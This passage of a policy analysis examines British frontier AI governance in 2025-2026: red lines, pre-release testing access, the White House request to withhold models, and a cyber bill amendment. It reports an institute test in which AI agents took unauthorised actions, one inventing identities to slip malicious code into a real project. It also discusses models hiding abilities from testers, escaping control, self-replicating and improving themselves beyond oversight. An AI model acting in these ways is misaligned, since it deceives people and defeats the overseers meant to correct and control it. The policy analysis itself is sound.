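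This is the closest Starmer's government came to a law on frontier AI, and it shows that ministers thought British rules could apply to foreign-owned companies. Ministers can use the power only against illegal content and the use of AI in a list of priority crimes. It would presumably cover a chatbot that helped a terrorist, but it might not cover a model that escaped its developer's control, because there may be no criminal and no illegal content. The section does not require anyone to submit a model to the institute before release.

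### Superintelligence and red lines

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had urged countries not to sign the Paris declaration, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it.

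A month earlier, scientists, former political leaders and Nobel laureates had launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. Their examples included uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and control of nuclear weapons, and actions an AI system might take by itself, such as copying itself without permission.

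Starmer's government put neither proposal into law. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, no country had a law specifically on superintelligence by October 2026, though there had been proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. (Narayan's claim that autumn that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already rested on copyright law and a shortage of data centres.)

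Ministers usually replied to demands for AI legislation by saying that existing regulators could deal with AI where people used it. That reply works reasonably well for some of the red lines, and a government that had criminalised nudification tools could hardly object in principle to banning a harmful use. The reply does not work for superintelligence or for a system that copies itself, because these may be dangerous before anyone uses them.

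The government was already measuring at least one of these dangers through the institute, whose tests had tracked a steep rise in models' success at simplified steps towards copying themselves. Campaigners wanted governments to treat the ability to self-replicate as a red line, but no British law specified what should happen if a model acquired it in full.

### The Delhi declaration

Governments did not agree on any such limits at the fourth summit in the Bletchley series, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The closing declaration was mostly about wider access to AI, economic growth, skills and science. It called for AI to be secure and trustworthy, but its initiatives were voluntary and it contained no ban.

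Britain and the United States both endorsed the Delhi text, along with China and about 80 other countries. This makes Britain's refusal in Paris a year earlier harder to explain by the concerns ministers gave at the time about governance and security, since they could have made much the same complaints about the Delhi text.

The most obvious difference is that Washington was willing to sign in Delhi. That fits the view that Britain's complaint in Paris was genuine but that it would still have signed if the Americans had. The evidence is only circumstantial, because the two texts differed and British negotiators may have won changes in Delhi that they failed to get in Paris.

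### Harmful uses and dangerous capabilities

Labour's record suggests that it would ban harmful uses of AI and tools made or adapted for them, but would only measure the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. Two of the three bans apply to tools before anyone has used them on a victim. These tools are meant to produce a particular kind of image, whereas a frontier model can do thousands of things, a few of them dangerous.

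There is a decent argument for treating the two differently. A child abuse image generator has no lawful use outside policing and research, so society loses nothing by banning it. A model that can correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure might help one person make a weapon and another develop a vaccine, and banning that ability would take it away from both.

If this was the government's principle, ministers never said so, though their preference for regulating AI at the point of use comes close. But Kyle's narrow bill would have singled out companies because their models were the most powerful, so Labour had accepted that capability alone could justify legal duties. Nobody explained why it could never justify a ban.

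The deepfake offence also suggests ministers were partly reacting to events. They had announced the nudification ban before the Grok scandal, but left the deepfake offence unused until the scandal broke. During the Lords debate on Grok, one peer called for a principled approach to new abuses of AI and warned that the alternative was "lurching from one crisis to the next".

The nudification law is an awkward precedent for a government that wanted to leave frontier developers alone. Once a tool falls within the offence, its supplier can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent abuse. British law has no comparable test for a company whose general-purpose model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, although the possible harm is far greater. Parliament could have required such a company to show that its safeguards were reasonable without banning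 the model.

### When testing comes too late

The case for measuring capabilities without banning them depends on tests finding the danger in time to act. That is a fair assumption for many risks. A model can't help a fraudster or a hacker until that person gets access to it, so testing before release leaves time to improve the safeguards, if the company is willing.

Loss of control is different because pre-release testing usually starts when a company has a nearly finished model, and by then its own staff may have been using that model for weeks. A model capable of escaping human control could do so during training, internal use or the test itself. The institute has already seen a small example of this in the routine cyber test where AI agents acted against real people and organisations. A capable enough model might also hide its abilities from the testers. The institute searched its past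 tests and found no such cases, but it could have missed some.

Testing can also come too late. If a hostile state copies a dangerous model before testers have finished with it, or the developer has already published its weights for anyone to download, the testers' findings can't undo that.

A government that waits for evidence before acting may get evidence of the worst outcomes only after they have happened. Kyle had said in Munich that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic, so this objection is hard for his government to dismiss.

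The government could still have made a reasonable case against a ban. Superintelligence is hard to define in law, so a statute would need a measurable proxy, such as the computing power used in training. That would catch some harmless systems and miss dangerous ones trained with less computing power. A British ban would also do little by itself while most of the leading developers were in the United States, although it would affect Google DeepMind in London. Somebody would still have to test models to find out which ones the ban covered.

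These are good reasons not to ban superintelligence in Britain alone. They are weak reasons to oppose an international limit, which is what the red-lines campaigners were asking for, and weaker still as reasons not to make companies notify the government before they train a very powerful model. Kyle had proposed that notification requirement in 2023. It would have given officials a chance to object before the model existed, but he left it out of the plan he announced in office.

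The government's best answer was its funding for alignment research. If that work succeeds, it will matter less that testing happens late. But the companies are not waiting for the results, and Starmer's government gave nobody the power to require them to.

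## Alignment with Washington and the withheld models of 2026

During 2026 the Trump administration gained something close to the power to hold back frontier models, and in September it asked American developers not to give British testers access to new ones. Burnham was prime minister by then, but the institute still worked under the voluntary arrangements he had inherited, and the dispute tested how reliable they were.

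### The partnership with CAISI

When the institute's American counterpart became CAISI in June 2025, it kept the job of testing models for national security threats and was also told to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The institute's closest partner therefore had instructions to resist the kind of law Peter Kyle was promising.

This does not seem to have hindered the technical work. The two bodies examined OpenAI's safeguards together that summer, and in 2026 both assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3.

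The governments put the partnership in writing in September 2025, when Starmer and Trump signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during the president's state visit. The memorandum covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, and was not legally binding. On AI, the two governments agreed to favour policies that encourage innovation and to do joint research. The institute and CAISI would work on better ways to measure what models can do, and exchange staff. The memorandum gave neither body a right to see a company's models.

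In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Washington had suspended the deal because American officials wanted more progress on trade. Their complaints included British food standards and the digital services tax, which Britain charges on the revenues of large technology companies. Frontier AI was not part of the dispute. The testers' work on Kimi K3 the following year suggests that their relationship depended little on the deal.

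### Agreement and dependence

By early 2026 the British and American governments agreed on much of AI policy. Both had refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, endorsed the Delhi declaration and directed their testers to focus on security. Neither had a national law requiring developers to submit a model before release. They differed over trade and online content, as the Grok dispute had shown that January.

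Critics who accused Labour of following Washington mostly objected to this kind of agreement. A British government can end it whenever it likes, but would find it much harder to end its dependence on American models. American companies own most frontier models, usually run them on their own computers, and have to obey American export law. Britain would therefore need American consent to test those models whether or not it agreed with Washington on other matters, and agreeing does not guarantee that consent.

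For a while this dependence did Britain little harm. In April 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

In June the American government placed temporary export restrictions on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes these as essentially a ban on foreign users. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. During a Lords debate on 16 June, a peer complained that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act. The institute had already tested both models, so the suspension mainly affected customers.

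Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It did so even though JD Vance had warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain still left release decisions to the developers, which was a bigger difference between the two countries than anything in the Paris declaration.

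### The first weeks of September

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Only selected American organisations could use it, because it would do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Anthropic said people could also misuse. Fable 5.1, which runs on the same underlying model but blocks that work, was generally available (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

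On 7 September Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain. Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, says the committee asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for an answer, and was then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne asked for a new date and a reply by 15 September. His letter does not mention Mythos 5.1, but it shows that Parliament was having trouble questioning the institute just as the institute was losing access to a new model.

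The *Financial Times* then reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute, although it had given similar American organisations access. By 9 September Kelly had reported that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and Jones (2026) agreed in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". According to Kelly, it also said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

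The news worried people in Whitehall and at the institute. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a British fear that only Washington would now review frontier models. Until then, the main doubt about voluntary access had been whether a company might one day refuse it. The company in this case, Anthropic, was one of the institute's closest collaborators and had shown its testers unfinished systems a year earlier.

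### The White House request

The wider dispute became public over four days:

- On Tuesday 22 September Burnham met Trump at the United Nations in New York. On the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- On Wednesday Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to Byrne about regulation. In his letter, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".
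- On Thursday Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.
- On Friday a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. De Zoete had also acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

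Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover the models released on the Tuesday. If so, the institute had already missed its chance to test them before their public release. It could presumably still use them as an ordinary customer, but customers do not get the internal documents or the versions with weaker safeguards that had made its earlier work so useful.

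Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Neither government published the request, so its date and exact terms are unknown.

### Why access failed

The first press reports presented the Mythos 5.1 case as Anthropic's decision. Politico's report two weeks later made it look more like compliance with the American government. Anthropic's launch announcement supports that reading, because it said the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. Anthropic would not have needed to coordinate with anyone if it had simply tired of British testers.

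A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the request. One was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. This concern has some merit, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional organisation with access is another place from which it could leak. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones. If American defenders get a head start, British defenders are exposed for longer, so the same concern is also a reason to give Britain early access.

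The official's other reason was that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier testing of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Ticong pointed out that Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a government review, as it did with Mythos 5.1, and asked why the newer model was different. Perhaps the policy had always been that Americans go first, and earlier reviews had finished so quickly that nobody in London noticed. Or the administration may have tightened its practice over the summer and described the new practice as long-standing.

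One possible reason for tightening it is the institute's cyber test in late July, in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. Across 122 runs, staff recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed, and paused some outside cyber evaluations.

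Nobody involved gave the incident as the reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. An American official could have read about it and decided the British testers were careless, and Anthropic might have wanted a pause for its own reasons. But the incident would not explain why the request also covered OpenAI's new models, unless officials had lost confidence in British testing generally.

The American request most likely caused the whole episode, though this is less certain for Mythos 5.1 than for the later models. Whether Anthropic agreed with the request or resented it, the company had good reason to comply, because in June the same government had forced its best models off the market within hours. OpenAI could see that too. Both companies were formally free to refuse either Washington or London, but only Washington had shown that it could act forcefully against a company that displeased it.

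After September, access to an American model required the developer's agreement and, at least in practice, the American government's consent. British ministers had usually described access as a matter between the institute and the developers. Britain's position had been limited since Bletchley, which gave it no claim to early access to American models.

### How access returned

On Sunday 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed its request. According to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The British government confirmed the change the next day. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was now evaluating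 "the latest generation of advanced AI models", following work with developers and the American government, but did not name the models.

*The Telegraph* said Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the United States, and he credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. The two accounts are compatible, but both favour the British side. The White House and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so there is no American explanation to compare with them.

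The administration may have changed its mind about allied testing in general. On 9 October its new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, a firmer line on safety than Trump had taken before. Or American officials may only have finished checking the September models, in which case the institute could face the same wait next time.

Narayan, the minister who had just announced the arrangement, told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that when the interviewer pressed him on whether the arrangement would last, he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

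The length of the interruption depends on when one starts counting. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts it at 17 days, the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. But Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, almost six weeks before the Cabinet Office's announcement. Later access could still reveal faults worth fixing, but the institute had missed the period in which Anthropic could have strengthened its safeguards before anyone used the model.

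Byrne's committee finally questioned the institute on 13 October, the day after the announcement. At the same hearing, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered questions about how they worked with the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

By December the government was describing access as normal again. The Conservative MP David Reed asked whether ministers had talked to Washington about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. In the written exchange, Reed and Elmore (2026), *USA*, the minister Chris Elmore answered on 3 December that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". His answer is good evidence that regular testing had resumed, but it is not a promise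 about any particular model. Ministers could have said much the same in early September, when the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra but not Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic was friendly too and evidently willing to cooperate with British institutions, but it still decided what they saw. On 4 December its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, told Byrne in a letter that the company greatly valued its work with the institute (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). In the same letter, she refused to let MPs see the parts of METR's report that Anthropic had removed as commercially sensitive, though she accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work.

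### Could a British law have compelled access?

The most direct law would require every frontier developer to give the institute its models before release, wherever the company keeps them. Parliament can legislate for conduct abroad, and Britain can enforce such a law against a company's British offices and revenue, but it cannot easily seize a model from an American data centre. The business committee acknowledged this difficulty in November, when it described most leading developers as outside Britain's jurisdictional reach.

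Such an order might still have helped in September, because the White House reportedly made only a request. Anthropic could have replied that it had a legal duty to the institute. American officials would then have had to give way or issue a formal order of their own, as they had quickly done in June. A company with its headquarters and most of its staff in the United States would almost certainly obey Washington if it received contradictory orders from the two governments. Testing the model remotely would not solve the problem, since the June restrictions applied to foreign users as well as to copies sent abroad.

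A more promising law would make sale in Britain conditional on testing. Britain already regulates medicines in roughly this way. A foreign manufacturer needs approval to sell a drug to British patients, but officials don't have to seize anything from its factory. The rule would apply to Britain's own market, which Britain controls. Its effect would have varied a lot among the models of September 2026.

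| Model | Who could use it at launch | Probable effect of a British sale condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Selected American organisations | None, because Anthropic was not selling it in Britain |
| Fable 5.1 | The general public | Anthropic would have had to submit it before selling it in Britain |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The general public | British launches would have waited until Washington allowed testing |

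The rule would therefore have missed the model that started the dispute. Parliament could have written it to cover the underlying model rather than the product. To sell Fable 5.1 in Britain, Anthropic would then also have had to show the institute the Mythos version. The company would have had to choose between breaking with the White House and keeping both versions off the British market for a while.

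The rule would probably have delayed the other models. If American officials had taken the same 17 days to change their minds, British customers would have waited about that much longer than American ones. That is a fairly short wait in exchange for a test, but the next one could be much longer, and businesses that depend on the newest models would complain. Jonathan Reynolds's objection that a British law could restrict access to technology developed overseas is therefore correct, but the American government had already cut off British users in June without one.

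A sale condition would also have done little against attackers abroad. Someone in another country can use a model to break into a British company's network whether or not the developer sells the model in Britain. Unlike a ban on sales, the institute's tests help defenders learn what to prepare for.

The better argument for a sale condition is that it would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a commercial reason to ask the White House to lift the request. In September, the British government had to persuade Washington by itself. If British sales had depended on testing, both companies would have lost money each day the request stood. Britain is a much smaller market than the United States, so this pressure would have been modest, but it might have been enough, given that American officials dropped the request within three weeks anyway.

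Parliament could also have passed a much lighter law requiring developers to disclose whether the institute had tested a model before its release. This would not have led to more tests, but MPs would have learned about Mythos 5.1 on the day of its launch rather than from a newspaper a week later.

No British law could have guaranteed access to models that the American government was determined to withhold, so the remaining option was an agreement with Washington. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that the institute should rely less on privileged access and do more to support independent testing companies and international research. Several national institutes and evaluators, including some in the United States, already use its open-source testing software, Inspect. These are sensible ways to keep Britain useful to its partners, but they would not let the institute examine a model that Washington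 wants to keep in the United States.

An agreement could have let the institute and CAISI test new models at the same time, or limited how long an American review could delay the British one. The Technology Prosperity Deal would have been an obvious place for such a clause, but British ministers negotiated it in 2025, when access was plentiful and they had less reason to ask for one. By December 2026, Krasodomski (2026) was arguing in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain would need both the United States and China on board to secure global guardrails against losing control of AI. Pre-release testing required cooperation only from the United States. The Cabinet Office had announced in October that access had returned, but it did not describe any terms.

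## The Burnham government's policy in autumn 2026

Burnham spent much of his first autumn as prime minister regaining access to American models, which only restored the position Starmer had left him. Other decisions could change British policy more. Burnham reorganised the departments that deal with AI, his ministers tried to add AI powers to a cybersecurity bill, and at the end of November he called for international guardrails to keep humans in control of AI.

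### AI policy after DSIT

By 11 September Burnham had abolished DSIT, the institute's home department. DSIT's responsibilities for science seem to have gone to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds, those for digital policy to the culture department under Lisa Nandy, and the lead on frontier AI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

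Burnham gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a place in Cabinet, which ministers of state, a middle rank, do not normally have. Narayan presented this as recognition of both the potential and the risks of AI. Lord Vallance, who had been Starmer's science minister, now chairs an AI Taskforce that reports directly to Burnham. On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

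AI therefore has more weight at the top of government than it had under Starmer, but more people also have a say in AI policy. In early October Breese described a government that wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

Peter Kyle had wanted an Act of Parliament to separate the institute from the department responsible for attracting AI investment. Burnham's reorganisation achieved some of that separation without an Act, since attracting investment is now presumably Reynolds's job. The separation is incomplete, because Narayan works across both departments, and a later prime minister could reverse it just as easily. The institute kept its staff and testing programme, which is good evidence that the new ministers valued it, though no law required them to preserve it.

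### Narayan's October programme

Narayan set out his plans on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London. He began with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children working in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so the government appointed four inspectors. He concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as new laws.

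The comparison is good, though it doesn't favour his policy. The inspectors had a legal right to enter mills and rules to enforce there, while the institute has the expertise but no right of entry and no rules to enforce.

The same day Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, gave Parliament the details:

- The government would extend a scheme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own software. Two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments.
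- Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.
- The government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify what developers claim about their systems.
- Ministers would consider adding protections against AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords.

Only the last of these might oblige a developer to do anything. Narayan did tell companies, in a message the Cabinet Office published with the announcement, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Sixteen companies had promised roughly that in Seoul in 2024. He announced no penalty for companies that did not comply.

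A month earlier, on 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring stronger powers, which would let them restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. These powers would have ended developers' sole control over releases, at least in Britain. Narayan did not mention them in his October statement, and ministers may have dropped them or not finished work on them.

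His general position was that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Together, these statements suggest that he would add clauses to existing bills to address particular dangers, and that he saw no need for a dedicated law on frontier models. Kendall had taken a similar position the previous December.

### Is superintelligence already banned?

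Narayan's claim that Britain has in effect banned superintelligence is weak. He based it on copyright law, which makes it hard to train a large model in Britain on other people's work, and on the country's shortage of data centres.

Copyright law restricts copying without permission, so a developer that bought licences or trained its model in another country could build a superintelligent system without breaking that law. The data centre shortage is not a law, and the government has been trying to end it since accepting Matt Clifford's action plan in January 2025. These barriers are a poor safeguard against losing control of AI, because a licensing deal and a new data centre would remove them.

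Neither obstacle would stop anyone in Britain from using a superintelligent system built in California. Narayan could fairly claim only that nobody is likely to train such a system in Britain soon. He did not seem to think the technology was far off, since he told his audience at Imperial that "we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence".

### The AI clause in the cyber bill

Starmer's government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update the Network and Information Systems Regulations, which impose security duties on operators of essential services such as energy, water and health care. At that point, the bill had little relevance to frontier AI developers.

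The *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025), as introduced, covers operators of essential services "whether or not the person is established in the United Kingdom". It would extend regulation to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers" that the authorities designate, according to the law firm Travers Smith's briefing, *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. It also lets a minister give directions to regulated organisations when a threat to network and information systems endangers national security.

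On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article in UnHerd, describes how it would work. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the bill could apply to both the model and its developer, treating the developer as a critical supplier. The government would then have broad discretion to inspect the developer, test its systems and require it to test its own models. A company that refused could face sanctions.

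Suppose a British electricity company uses an American model to monitor its network, and the model tries to switch off equipment it was never meant to control. An engineer stops it and no customer loses power. Today the company might tell nobody, and the developer can decline to answer questions from British officials. Under the bill as ministers want to amend it, the company might have to report the near miss. Officials could then approach the developer, examine the model and order tests to find out whether it would do the same elsewhere.

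The amendment sets out the powers only in outline, and ministers would have to consult industry and make secondary legislation (detailed rules under an Act, which Parliament approves or rejects but can rarely change) before using them, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports. Starmer's government took its power over chatbots in a similar way, through the Crime and Policing Act. Both leave hard choices for ministers to settle later, such as which companies to cover and how large a danger must be for the powers to apply.

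### A way to learn from incidents, or a power over developers

Ministers presented the amendment as a way to understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and to prevent more of them. The Cabinet Office had already said it wanted to know about near misses and to protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control. Smith thought the government was quietly taking power to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world.

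These accounts are more compatible than they sound, because ministers were describing the policy's purpose and Smith was describing how far its powers would extend. An investigator who wants to know why a model went wrong in a British hospital needs information from its developer, usually an American company. Even a modest scheme for learning from incidents would need some power over foreign developers to work when they refused to cooperate.

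Smith seems closer to the truth about the extent of the powers. A duty to report incidents and answer questions would be enough for officials to learn from past failures. A power to make developers test their models goes further, because officials could use it to look for failures that have not happened yet. Smith opposes the clause and may have given it the widest possible reading, and secondary legislation could narrow it considerably. But companies would be unwise to assume that the power will be used only as the ministers who took it first intended.

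Smith overstates the scheme's geographic reach. A developer with no connection to an essential service in Britain would apparently stay outside it. That exception may not matter much in practice, since a British power company or hospital will eventually use any model good enough to sell widely.

The connection to essential services also makes this a different law from Kyle's narrow bill. Kyle wanted to reach models because they were powerful, and the institute's work depends on seeing them before release. The cyber bill would reach a developer because somebody in Britain was already using its model. It would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which nobody in Britain could yet use. (Officials might argue that a company already covered because of an old model should have to test its next one as well, and it would be useful to have a minister's answer to that in the official record.)

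Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair. The government tabled the clause at the last Lords stage where peers normally make substantial changes, and expected them to debate it a week later. MPs would have only a short debate on whatever the Lords sent back. Labour had been promising since July 2024 to consult on an AI law but never did, and then it asked Parliament to approve its first powers over developers within days.

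The bill was still not law on 30 November. That day, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promised that the government would pass it and announced a further amendment committing ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services. A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had made their omission from the bill embarrassing.

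### Seven per cent of releases

Smith argued against the clause using research by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI compared model releases in Britain and the European Union with those in the United States, and found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith took this as a sign that regulatory friction was already slowing British access to frontier models, and feared that the new clause would slow it further.

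The numbers are useful, but they don't support that argument very well. Britain had no law on frontier AI when developers held back the 7%, so such a law cannot have been the cause. The cause might have been data protection rules, online safety duties, American export controls, or a company's ordinary decision to launch at home first.

The comparison with the EU is more relevant, because the EU has an AI Act and Britain does not. The gap between them is four percentage points. The AI Act is unlikely to have caused all of it, since many other European rules affect technology companies. Even if it did, about 89% of releases still reached Europeans on time. The combined figure also counts a launch that came a week late the same as a model that never arrived, though these are very different losses for a business.

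A British testing law might still cause delays, and a few weeks can matter to a hospital or bank trying to fix its software before attackers find the flaws. Smith gave the example of a vulnerability that someone had just found, using OpenAI's tools, in PHP, a programming language that experts believe most websites use. Britain depends on foreign models for work like this. The GovAI figures suggest that the harm from regulation would be real but fairly small, and ministers who oppose a law would need better evidence than this to show that the harm outweighs the benefits.

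### The institute's warning

The Liaison Committee brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees to question the prime minister. On 30 November Burnham read the committee two passages from a letter the institute had sent him the day before, and published the whole letter that afternoon.

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could come to build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. They believed, also with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

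*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the directors were blunter in other passages, warning that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always behaves as its developers want. They also knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques could ensure the safety of more capable systems. To show how far automation had gone, they cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' work in September was worth about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

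This message was much more serious than anything ministers had previously cited from the institute. Its earlier findings were mostly about how a finished model could help a criminal or a hostile state. The letter was about how companies make models, which pre-release testing barely covers, and about a danger that might arise before a company had a model to submit for testing.

It was also a good example of testing working as intended. The institute had warned the prime minister directly, and he made the warning public within a day. Burnham credited Sunak and called the institute "a global asset", according to the transcript published that evening as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

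Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise could come from organisations getting better at recognising such attacks or more willing to report them, but these changes are unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

### Four guardrails

Burnham called his response "drawing a line in the sand". He told the committee that humans had to remain in control of AI, and he offered four principles, or guardrails, as the start of an international conversation.

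| Guardrail | What it asks for | Does it forbid anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Perhaps, if governments applied it strictly |
| Transparency | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | No, it asks for disclosure |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the laboratories | No, it asks for access |
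| AI for good | Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from bad actors | Perhaps, if it limited who could obtain a dangerous model |

Transparency and verification extend Sunak's approach by asking companies to reveal more and let more people check it. Placing experts inside the laboratories would be a considerable change, because they could watch a model during its development. That would partly answer the objection that pre-release tests come too late to prevent a loss of control.

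But an expert who found a company taking reckless risks would still need to report it to someone with the power to act, and Burnham did not propose creating such a role or power.

The control guardrail is the only one that could become a red line in the strict sense. Read literally, it would rule out every frontier model on the market, because it lets developers build only AI that does what people want, and nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Burnham clearly did not mean to ban them all, so the principle must allow some failure, but he did not say how much.

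Governments could have agreed on a narrower rule that no company may let AI design and train its successor without human involvement. Burnham described the approach of systems capable of this as "a dangerous tipping point". The rule would have been fairly clear, though hard to enforce without inspectors in the laboratories. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he did not ask them to keep humans involved in designing and training new systems.

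In this respect the guardrails are weaker than the Seoul commitments, in which companies at least promised to stop if they could not keep a severe risk below a threshold they had set themselves.

The fourth guardrail might prove the most awkward, although it sounds the mildest. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can keep bad actors from using it. If the government applied the principle strictly, it would therefore rule out open release of the most dangerous models, which would bring Britain into conflict with several Chinese and American companies. If the principle means only that AI ought to benefit humanity, it would rule out nothing. Burnham's remarks allow either reading. He told the committee that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors" but described the principle mainly as a way to get the most from the technology.

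### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants governments to agree on these principles in a "Manchester Compact" during 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. The institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States will hand over the presidency. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

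The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes the United States and China, without which no limit on frontier AI would have much effect. But it works by consensus, and its agreements are not legally binding. Britain will need a text that both countries can sign, and the usual way to get one is to remove whatever either objects to. The Paris and Delhi declarations emphasised shared aims for much the same reason.

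Burnham had some grounds for optimism. He told the committee that people in the leading laboratories were worried about the pace of development and had said governments needed to intervene. He had spoken two days earlier to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

Byrne, who sits on the Liaison Committee, was less sure that the companies would cooperate. He pointed to Anthropic's redactions of an outside evaluator's evidence. The company had been entitled to make them, and would still be entitled to under a voluntary compact.

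The Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. Because these purposes are so broad, the £120 million promised in October is a better guide to the institute's own budget than the total.

### Enacted, proposed or only said

By early December, Burnham's ministers had talked about changing three of the four parts of Sunak's policy, but they had not yet changed any of them in law.

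| Part of the stance | Burnham's position by early December 2026 | Status |
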